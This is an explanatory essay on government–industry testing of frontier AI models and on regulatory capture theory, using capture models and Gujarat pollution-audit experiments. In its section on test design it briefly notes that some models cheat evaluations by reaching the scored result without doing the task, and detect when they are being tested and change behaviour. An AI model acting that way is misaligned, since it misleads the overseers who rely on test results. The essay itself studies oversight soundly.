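# Public technical capacity and joint government–industry work on frontier AI testing and standards

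## Joint testing, shared standards and the question of public capacity

In joint testing, a public body evaluates an AI company's model under an agreement with that company. Governments use it mainly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and prefer to test a model before its public release (pre-deployment evaluation). Only a handful of companies train such models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The public bodies that run the tests also help write technical standards, which specify how to measure, build or manage a model. Companies usually follow a standard by choice, unless a law refers to it.

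Joint testing and shared standards work make the overseer a partner of the firms it oversees, and the firms know far more about their products. It therefore matters whether the public body has its own technical capacity, and what happens to the joint work when that capacity is limited or when the firms have captured the body, steering its decisions towards their interests instead of the public's.

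### Why governments and developers work together

The plainest reason for joint testing is that developers have the models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that until recently governments learnt of a new frontier model only after the company announced it, unless the company chose to tell them earlier. Developers also employ most of the people who know how to build and probe these systems. Governments hold classified knowledge of threats, such as what hostile groups have tried and where they got stuck. They can also make and enforce law, and they answer to the public that has to live with the results.

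Scale AI, which builds tests for businesses and governments, described much the same division of labour in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), saying that it knew how to construct good evaluations while the government understood the risks and could bring people together. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives a developer's version and adds public trust to the expected benefits. Companies benefit from that trust. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American testing centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The request could equally reflect public spirit or a wish for a competent, friendly counterpart in government.

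### The three public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It works with developers by agreement, and its partners include Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

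The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025), writing a day later, dates the announcement to 3 June 2025. The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

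The centre was most recently renamed probably between 29 September and 28 October 2026. President Trump issued the order in the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that a September order told all agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" or "SI". By 28 October FedScoop was describing the centre as "recently renamed".

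The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024. The office enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it can legally require developers to provide information and can fine them.

### From agreement to response

Joint testing starts with a signed agreement. In May 2026 the American centre, then still called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which it announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover evaluation of models before and after release, shared research, and testing in classified settings. They are voluntary, so their value depends on the developers' continued willingness to cooperate.

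The developer then gives the testers access. The model that ordinary customers use is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and filters may block some of what gets through. Those refusals would keep testers from seeing what the model can do, so developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. Access can also include internal records. Testers may have little time when a release date is near.

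Test design means choosing a danger, turning it into tasks and deciding what counts as success. When Scale built the DualChem test with CAISSI, it asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts compiled 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The test was meant to measure uplift, the help that a model gives people beyond what they already know. Scale kept the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the underlying ability.

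In April 2024 the AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free software framework for running tests. It handles prompts, extended conversations, tool use, and grading by a second model. Testers have to work to draw out a model's best performance, because a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that they didn't try hard enough. High scores can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat by reaching the scored result without doing the task, a problem the American centre's staff have written about. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a harder problem, which is that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour during it.

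The testers write up their findings and send them to the developer. Other parts of government may also see the findings or take part in the testing; CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, for that purpose. Publication is a separate decision. The British and American institutes published accounts of their 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but many evaluations concern models that the public has never seen.

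The developer largely decides what happens next. It can strengthen a safeguard and invite a retest, delay the release, describe the findings in its system card (the document that reports a model's tests and risks at release), or carry on as planned. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and such improvements are indeed voluntary in Britain and the United States. In the EU, the AI Office has legal means to follow up a serious finding.

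Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's involvement, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. The American centre has assessed two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of a third Chinese model's hacking ability, which the centre and AISI carried out in July 2026. That work was joint between the two governments, with no suggestion that the developer took part. These cases show what public testers can do when access is not an obstacle.

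### Writing a technical standard

Some standards start as testing practice. Someone finds a way to measure a risk, others copy it, and eventually a committee or agency tries to write down how to do it properly. In the simplest American procedure, NIST staff publish a draft, collect comments, revise it, and repeat if necessary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is early in that cycle. The agency issued the draft on 24 November 2026 and gave the public ninety days to comment, until 22 February 2027. The draft covers uplift, which DualChem tries to measure in chemistry.

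Strictly speaking, that document is a guideline. Formal standards come from standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Experts, many of them employed by companies, sit on these organisations' committees and negotiate a text line by line until the members approve it. Public agencies can also take part. Part of CAISSI's job is to work with NIST staff to "assist industry to develop voluntary standards", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

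Voluntary standards can carry legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The wording a standards committee chooses can therefore determine what the law requires in practice. A public official who objects to a weak measure has to explain why it is weak and propose a better one, which takes much the same skill as testing a model.

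### What technical capacity consists of

Independent technical capacity is a public body's ability to design, run and interpret tests without relying on the developer's staff, tools or judgment. It requires people who understand the models and the dangers, along with test tools and computing power that the body controls. It also requires the ability to interpret results, which is easy to underrate.

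Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem, and the best answered roughly 67% of the dual-use questions correctly. If all 600 questions counted towards this figure and were a random sample of the questions a malicious user might ask, the standard error would be √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 63% to 71%. This interval depends on random sampling, but experts chose the questions. Because intervals depend on such assumptions, NIST guidance urges evaluators to state explicitly the statistical model they use.

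No formula converts a test result of 67% into the probability that a novice would succeed in making something dangerous. Estimating that probability requires judgment from someone who knows chemistry and how real attackers have failed. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself. A government that can do this has one part of public technical capacity, even if it bought the test from someone else.

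The word "independent" in "independent technical capacity" can mislead. It means able to manage without the developer's help, and implies nothing about freedom from pressure. The recruitment text on the AI Security Institute home page also groups different things together, listing technical staff, computing resources and "priority access to top models" as attractions of the job. Only the staff and computing resources are capacity, because developers grant access and can withhold it.

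Four properties therefore need to be kept separate. Capacity is having the skill and the means to use it. Access is what the developer lets testers see and use. Legal power is authority under the law to demand access or information, or to order changes. Independence is freedom from steering by industry (capture) or by elected leaders and their staff (political control).

Real bodies often have one of these without the rest:

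- Scale has skill. It can build a test and run it on 30 models, but it cannot order a developer to do anything, and private companies are among its customers.
- The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, gets access to models by buying them. It signed an agreement with the American testing centre for help in evaluating them, and it does not regulate their developers.
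- The Wisconsin Supreme Court had legal power in *State v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. As Rost recounts, the court could not verify the program's secret method. It required written warnings and barred judges from treating the score as decisive. (Courts are independent as well, which did not help this one to see inside the program.)
- The Associated Press has independence. It could report in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, but it cannot test an unreleased model or compel anyone to hand one over.

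The properties are more effective in combination. Rost borrows the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an overseer must be able to observe conduct, demand a justification before a competent body, and impose consequences. These abilities are close to the access, capacity and legal power described above. Rost rates accountability as strong at the US Food and Drug Administration, whose reviewers can still assess most of the narrow AI devices submitted to them and which can order recalls. It is unclear whether the rating would hold for devices built on frontier models, since the agency had authorised no generative AI devices when Rost wrote.

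Bovens's list omits independence, which can be lacking even when everything on the list appears to be in order. CAISI's mandate includes both evaluating American developers' models and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A competent tester could do both jobs honestly, but the second gives it a reason to hope it finds nothing alarming in the models.

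### Four claims and the evidence for them

Arguments for well-staffed public testers tend to bundle together several claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. Capacity is necessary. Without it, joint tests and standards cannot give the public findings it can rely on.
2. Capacity is sufficient. A skilled public body will produce good oversight more or less by itself.
3. Thin capacity makes the public body depend on the firm for its facts, its tests or its reading of the results.
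4. Capture can undo capacity that already exists.

Few people would say outright that technical capacity is enough for effective public oversight, though proposals that stop at hiring more engineers depend on that claim. A single skilled public body that found a serious fault and could get nothing done about it would disprove the claim. This could happen because the body lacked legal power, even if industry had not captured it.

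Whether governments need much technical capacity of their own is harder to settle. A government could depend on a firm without harm if the firm reports honestly or if courts punish it heavily for lying, and it might then manage with little capacity of its own. Rost plausibly assumes that all oversight requires the ability to evaluate independently, but does not show this. Rost also compares six arrangements, from sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments, and finds more strain where the overseer is further behind. But those arrangements also tend to have weaker institutions, and Rost accepts that six cases are not enough to separate the two explanations.

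Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, but none is good for all of them. Formal models of regulation show what follows if, say, a regulator can learn a firm's costs only from the firm, but they cannot show that AI fits the assumptions. Experiments on inspectors and auditors come closest to establishing cause because researchers can randomly assign the rules people face, but they come from other industries, whose products are much easier to inspect. Case histories from aviation, cars and nuclear power show how regulators' dependence on industry builds up over years. But inquiries usually follow disasters, so there is much less of a record of regulators that relied on their industry without mishap.

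Published joint tests can reveal whether public testers find faults that developers missed, but they are a selected sample. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and even the voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 remained unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). AISI, CAISI and the AI Office are a natural comparison because they differ in skill, legal power and independence, but they also differ in nearly everything else and are only a few years old.

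For standards, membership lists and successive drafts establish who took part and whose wording survived, but they can't show what the text would have been with other participants. Studies of corporate influence face a similar but more serious problem, because a regulator that adopts a company's position may have given in to the company or found that it was right.

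## What theories of regulation predict when the regulator knows less than the firm

Theories of regulation disagree about what happens when a firm knows more than its regulator, a situation economists call asymmetric information. The regulator may simply make more mistakes, or the firm may exploit its advantage to get its way. The firm's advantage may also hardly matter if the politicians behind the regulator have already sided with the industry. A small calculation makes these possibilities easier to compare.

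### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that one new AI model in five has a dangerous flaw, and that a public tester finds an existing flaw with probability d and never raises a false alarm. When the tester reports nothing wrong, either the model is sound (probability 0.8) or it has a flaw that the tester missed (probability 0.2(1 − d)). The chance of a flaw after a clean report is therefore:

0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8)

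This comes to 2.4% for an able tester with d = 0.9. For a weak tester with d = 0.3, it is 14.9%, not far below the 20% assumed without testing.

If the able tester still finds 90% of flaws but half of its findings are never reported, its effective d falls to 0.45 and the chance of a flaw after a clean report rises to 12.1%. If two thirds of the findings go unreported, its clean report is exactly as informative as the weak tester's.

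| Tester | Effective d | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 20.0% |
| Weak | 0.3 | 14.9% |
| Able, half of findings suppressed | 0.45 | 12.1% |
| Able | 0.9 | 2.4% |

Suppression does more damage than the table suggests. People can discount reports from a tester they know is weak. But someone who knows about the able tester's skill and doesn't know about the suppression will estimate the chance of a flaw at 2.4%, about a fifth of its true value.

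These numbers are invented. A real tester's d would vary from one danger to another and depend partly on the developer, since poor access or too little time lowers even a skilled team's d.

### Why an agency would hide what it found

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, built a formal model of this kind of suppression, involving a monopoly firm, a regulatory agency and Congress. The firm's costs are either low or high, and at first only the firm knows which. Congress sets the firm's payment but has no time or expertise to investigate, so it relies on the agency. The agency learns the truth with probability p, which depends on its budget. If it finds evidence, it can show it to Congress or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot fabricate evidence.

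A low-cost firm gains when Congress is uninformed, because it can pose as a high-cost firm and collect a more generous payment for less effort. An honest report from the regulatory agency would eliminate this gain, R, so the firm is willing to spend up to R to keep the agency quiet. Favours worth $1 to the agency cost the firm $(1 + λ), where λ reflects factors such as legal risk and officials' preference for money over favours. Congress can keep the agency honest by rewarding it for evidence, and the reward must be at least R/(1 + λ). For example, if R is $60 and λ is 0.5, the reward must be at least $40.

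Rewards cost public money, so Congress also reduces what the firm can gain from concealment by offering a contract closer to reimbursement of costs. Under such a contract, a low-cost firm gains less by posing as a high-cost one, but it also has less reason to cut its costs. The possibility of capture therefore leaves the public worse off even if no official ever accepts a favour.

Cash bribes are rare, and Laffont and Tirole consider subtler favours. Officials may hope for a job in the industry or have friends there. The industry can also refrain from criticising the agency in public, or work through elected politicians who influence the agency. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who controls contractors too firmly might damage his chances of a second career. Rules against taking such jobs can make it harder for agencies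 to hire experts, which is a serious drawback where expertise is scarce, as it is in frontier AI.

The model also predicts that the groups with power over the agency are those that benefit from concealment, because the agency's discretion consists of hiding information. In one version, environmentalists want the firm to produce less, and they do better when Congress is uninformed. They become what Laffont and Tirole call "objective accomplices" of the firm. Consumers have no such power because they want the information disclosed and have no reason to pay for silence. In AI testing, a developer with a flawed AI model is in the same position as the firm, and the people the flaw might harm are in the same position as consumers.

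Here p is the tester's d from the earlier calculation. A bigger budget raises it, but the agency also needs a reason to report what it finds. Hiring excellent testers is not enough if their careers suffer when they deliver bad news.

The version published three years later, Laffont and Tirole (1991), keeps the main results. Both versions rely on the assumption that Congress wants to serve the public. Laffont and Tirole call this an oversimplification and defend it as a first step. The assumption leaves no room for political control. The model also fixes p in advance, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme can lower it by restricting access.

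### When politicians side with the industry

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, had no such faith in elected politicians. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce people, and firms want to use that power. They may seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more to them than cash, because subsidies attract new firms that want a share. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

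Voters tolerate policies that favor an industry because each one costs them little and learning about it takes effort. Stigler estimated that oil import quotas cost $5 billion or more a year, spread across the whole American population. The oil industry's gains were concentrated, and it could offer politicians votes and money. A representative who refuses the requests of ten large industries can expect all ten to support an opponent.

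Technical knowledge plays almost no part in Stigler's account. An agency full of skilled engineers would still serve the industry if the politicians who control it did. Stigler thought criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, reformers would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than serving the industry. Laffont and Tirole's reward for honest reports is a similar remedy, though they leave out the politics.

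The theory also implies a risk of too much AI regulation. Large developers might welcome expensive tests and complicated standards that smaller rivals could not afford. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects early AI rules to entrench the big technology companies and would rather leave most problems to courts applying the general law of contracts, fraud and injury. But courts also need facts, and in *Loomis* the court could not examine how the sentencing program worked.

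Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states set looser truck weight limits where trucks competed less with railroads. Competition with railroads, the number of farm trucks and the quality of the roads together explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His results on occupational licensing were even weaker. A reassessment in ProMarket, fifty years after publication, lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article made the phrase "regulatory capture" famous without ever using it.

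His cases concern prices and market entry, where what benefits the industry usually harms the public. Their interests overlap more on safety, because an accident can hurt the whole industry. A developer might therefore want strict tests for its competitors and even, within limits, for itself.

### Influence without a bargain

Stigler's politicians and Laffont and Tirole's officials know what they get in return for their help. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this classic, material view of capture with newer accounts of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry persuades regulators to think as it does. A third possibility is that officials keep their own opinions but lose control because they cannot cope with the information that industry sends them.

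*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens in American rulemaking. The law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives and sets no limit on their length. Companies that can afford it send letters, technical reports, follow-up memoranda and petitions, and can sue if the agency overlooks something. The agency's staff fall behind. Public interest groups could help by challenging the weak points, but they drop out when they run out of money or cannot explain an obscure technical dispute to their donors. The agency is then left with only one well-informed party. This can happen even when officials are honest and determined and the companies do not intend it.

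Firms have more influence over rules that get little public attention. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was issuing about 300 rules a year, and Wagner and two colleagues found that major newspapers had mentioned only about 15% of its ninety standards for toxic air emissions. Wagner's proposed remedies include limits on what participants may file, paid advocates for groups that would otherwise be absent, and a protected early stage in which the agency's own experts draft a rule before anyone lobbies them. The last remedy works only if the agency has experts who can write the draft.

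The legal scholar Steven Croley disputed this diagnosis. Wagner reports his argument that agencies allow for bias in what companies tell them and that opponents quickly rebut it. This is a fair reply where opponents have the means to take part. But in frontier AI, few outsiders can check a developer's claims about an unreleased model, because most cannot use it.

Wagner's mechanism fits the writing of AI standards better than it fits testing. A committee or agency that invites comments on a draft can receive more than it can handle, although a voluntary guideline is less likely to draw a lawsuit than a binding rule. In testing, the more likely problem is too little information. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, quotes the law professor Nicholas Bagley on an agency that depends on a firm's information and lacks the "means or ability to review that information skeptically".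 Both problems can usefully be called "information capture", because the industry gains influence when the regulator relies on its facts and analysis, and more capacity helps the regulator with both.

It may not help with Kwak's own subject, cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status, or move in the same social circles. Some of the support comes from laboratory experiments. When researchers sorted participants into arbitrary groups, the participants gave more money to members of their own group. People who received the title of "star" after a trivia quiz got better offers in a bargaining game, even though the researchers had in effect assigned the title at random.

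Kwak applies this to American financial regulators before the 2007–2008 crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models in exchange for oversight powers that it hardly used. Years later, when a consumer protection team visited a large bank, an executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

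If Kwak is right, hiring for skill can make a testing body less independent. The people best able to test a frontier model have often trained with the people who built it, and may hope to work with them. Recruiting them raises the body's d, but also makes its staff more likely to find a developer's explanation of a bad result reasonable. Group loyalty can also draw a regulator toward industry's critics. Many people join the EPA because they care about the environment, and critics have accused it of being too close to environmental groups. A testing body that attracts people worried about AI could develop a similar culture.

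### How much proof a charge of capture needs

Cultural capture is very hard to demonstrate, because an official who adopts the industry's view can nearly always give a respectable reason for it. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on regulators' social ties are scarce.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people are generally too quick to accuse regulators of capture. Their favourite example is an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, assured a railroad president that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture, but it is only evidence of what Olney predicted, not of what the commission later did. Loose accusations also do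 harm, since critics often use them to call for abolishing a regulator that could be repaired.

Their definition, as Kwak reports it, requires that regulation repeatedly depart from the public interest and move towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's own "intent and action" have caused this. Evidence that a company got its way is therefore not enough. Philip Wallach's review in The New Rambler, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that the editors themselves doubt whether any case satisfies it without controversy. They suggest that the closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, one of Stigler's examples, and even there the evidence is weaker than most people suppose.

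Judging a charge of capture in a technical field takes technical skill. If a testing body drops a test after a developer complains, for example, an outsider has to understand the test to know whether the complaint was justified. Because this definition requires intent, the accidental information overload Wagner describes would not count as capture, and neither would a small team's honest reliance on a developer's analysis, though both could lead to decisions that are just as bad for the public.

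Kwak also distinguishes weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off. The able tester that loses half of its findings looks like weak capture, since its clean report still lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 12.1%. But if people believe the figure is 2.4% and use the model where they would otherwise have been careful, the test could do more harm than no test.

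### What makes a developer disclose a flaw

So far the tester has had to find every flaw unaided, but the developer may already know about some of them. Suppose disclosing a flaw would lose the developer 40, through a delayed release or lost customers, for example. If it keeps quiet and the tester finds the flaw, it pays a penalty. If the developer considers only these losses, it will disclose when the penalty multiplied by d, the chance that the tester finds the flaw, is greater than 40.

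With a penalty of 100, the developer discloses the flaw if d is above 0.4, so it discloses to the able tester but not to the weak one. With a penalty of 30, it hides the flaw even from the able tester, because the expected penalty is only 0.9 × 30 = 27. It would hide the flaw from a perfect tester too, since 30 is less than 40, so further hiring at the public body would not change its decision.

An able tester is useful even without sanctions, because it still finds nine flaws in ten. But a sanction can substitute for much of that skill. Suppose the developer knows about four fifths of its dangerous flaws, and a middling tester with d = 0.5 is backed by the penalty of 100. The developer discloses the flaws it knows about, and the tester catches half of the rest. If the developer discloses nothing and the test is clean, the chance of a flaw is 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%, the same as when the able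 tester faces a developer that hides everything.

Suppressing findings weakens this effect abruptly. With a penalty of 100 and half of the able tester's findings suppressed, the expected penalty is 45 and the developer still discloses the flaw. If 60% are suppressed, the expected penalty falls to 36 and the developer hides the flaw.

Most real developers also care about their reputation, which adds to the penalty for concealment but makes admitting a flaw more damaging. Many fear a disaster for its own sake and would report a serious danger without the threat of a penalty. But a penalty for hiding known flaws gives a company a reason not to look for them. Where testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the penalty can stop taking part, so a government cannot raise it very far unless it has the legal power to demand access.

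The developer will also deal with the same public body over its next model. Suppose a developer caught hiding a flaw loses a working relationship worth V, perhaps because the government stops sharing intelligence about threats. It now discloses when d(30 + V) is greater than 40. The relationship must be worth about 15 for this to hold with the able tester, and more than 103 with the weak one. The risk of losing the relationship can replace part of the penalty, but it works much better when the developer expects to be caught.

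### Theories that ask less of the regulator

Cooperative regulation depends on repeated dealings between the regulator and the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), argue that a regulator should begin with persuasion, move up through warnings and fines if the firm does not cooperate, and revoke its licence only as a last resort. The regulator should return to cooperation when the firm does. This spares honest firms an expensive fight and lets the regulator concentrate on the others.

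They recognise that cooperation invites capture, and propose adding a public interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. This would put a party that gains from disclosure in the room when the regulator and the firm are tempted to withhold information. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that watchdog groups could improve matters by bringing their own information and checking the agency. Wagner's work shows that the idea could fail if the group cannot follow the technical discussion. The approach still requires a regulator skilled enough to recognise when a firm has stopped cooperating, a credible sanction, and a third party with its own experts. In AI testing, the third party would also need access to unreleased models and perhaps to classified findings,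 which developers and governments would be reluctant to grant.

Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), suggest regulating how a firm plans when firms differ and results are hard to measure. The regulator can require each firm to identify its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records of what it does, as food safety rules do. It can instead prescribe a technology if all firms are much alike, or set a performance target if it can measure the result. Management-based regulation suits frontier AI because nobody has a good measure of how safe a model is and developers know their own systems best.

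Such a regulator needs fewer laboratory skills, but it has to distinguish a plan that works from one that merely reads well. It must be able to ask why a developer left out a hazard, whether the developer's tests could have detected it, and whether staff followed the plan when a release date was close. If the regulator can check only that a plan exists, developers will have little reason to do more than write one. Occasional independent tests would help, because a dangerous flaw in a model that passed every internal check is evidence that the plan is inadequate.

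*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving most of the technical work to private regulators. The government would set the outcomes, license private bodies to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could pay salaries that a civil service cannot. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a related scheme in which participation is optional.

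Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. American banking provides a precedent from the public sector. According to Kwak, the Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to court fee-paying institutions with promises of lax regulation, and it let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that it looked healthier than it was. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to take away the licence of a private regulator that fails, which requires the government to know which ones are failing.

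Using the earlier figures, suppose the government retests 20 models that a private regulator has reported as clean. The government's team has d = 0.9, and its chance of catching a flaw does not depend on why the private regulator didn't report it. If the private regulator is able but suppresses half of its findings, the government will find at least one flaw about 90% of the time. If the regulator is able and honest, the government will still find one about 36% of the time, so a single discovery proves little. A weak government team (d = 0.3) would find a flaw in the dishonest regulator's models only about half the time. Because so few companies train frontier models, one private regulator could take a long time to certify 20 of them.

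## Experiments and statistical studies of inspectors and auditors

Theories of capture can explain why a capable inspector might keep quiet, but measuring how often this happens requires data. Six studies, none of them about AI, provide such data from factories, banks, a patent office and a drug regulator. The strongest evidence comes from two randomised experiments on pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers decided by lot which plants faced new rules. The other four studies rely on chance features of scheduling and administration that approximate random assignment to varying degrees.

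### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme has required many of the more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollution. To qualify, each four-person audit team must cover environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the board recertifies it every two years.

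Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

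1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

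Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors at these plants reported 93% of readings as within it. They reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The surprise checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If officials had set a limit that suited the plants, the true readings would have bunched just below it too.

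Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

These results can replace the invented numbers in the earlier calculation of what a clean report is worth. The table assumes that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly over the limit | 44% | 38% |
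| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance of a violation after a clean report | 34% | 8% |

The second row is the effective d of the earlier calculation, and the two values happen to fall close to those of the weak tester (0.3) and the able one (0.9). But the auditors under the old rules were not less able. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations where the new rules applied. Someone who saw only the old reports might have concluded that Gujarat needed better-trained auditors. (The comparison within firms is less certain once it also allows for the true pollution at each plant, with a p-value of 0.12.)

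Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take higher pay and report as before. With checks alone, auditors who wanted plants to rehire them would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers introduced the bonus everywhere at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

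About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

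The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, perhaps because the board reserved severe penalties mostly for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor was honest, which is consistent with the earlier disclosure calculation.

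The experiment's two years may have been too short for auditors to learn to collude with the people checking them. Each year, about 30% of the plants under each system filed no audit. The regulator was also unusually willing to reform. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the board approved the changes and had members on the study team. The experiment therefore shows what a regulator can achieve when it wants accurate reports, but it gives no reason to think a captured regulator would adopt the same reforms.

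### More visits without better information

If auditors hired by plants are unreliable, the government could send more of its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an overlapping experiment in which the same researchers tested this. It covered 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit study. The board had been visiting each plant a little more than once a year on average. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for half the plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

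The extra inspections barely improved compliance. The extra inspectors could measure pollution, but they were assigned to plants at random, and many of those plants were not far over the limit. The board's own inspectors, who chose where to go, found more of the extreme violators. Weaker follow-up does not seem to explain the result, because the officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections belonged to the experiment and, according to a supplementary analysis by Duflo and colleagues, treated similar findings alike. A letter reminding plants of their legal obligations had no detectable effect.

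The researchers built a model of the board's behaviour and fitted it to the experiment, to separate the effect of the number of visits from the effect of choosing which plants to visit. In the model, the board sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to do the most good. Half of the plants get fewer than one visit a year, while those the board expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Simulations imply that visits chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This estimate depends on the model being right, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment.

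The board's information was still poor, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. For a public testing body, the result suggests that more staff time and computing power will achieve little if nobody knows which dangers to look for, so the number of staff is an incomplete measure of technical capacity.

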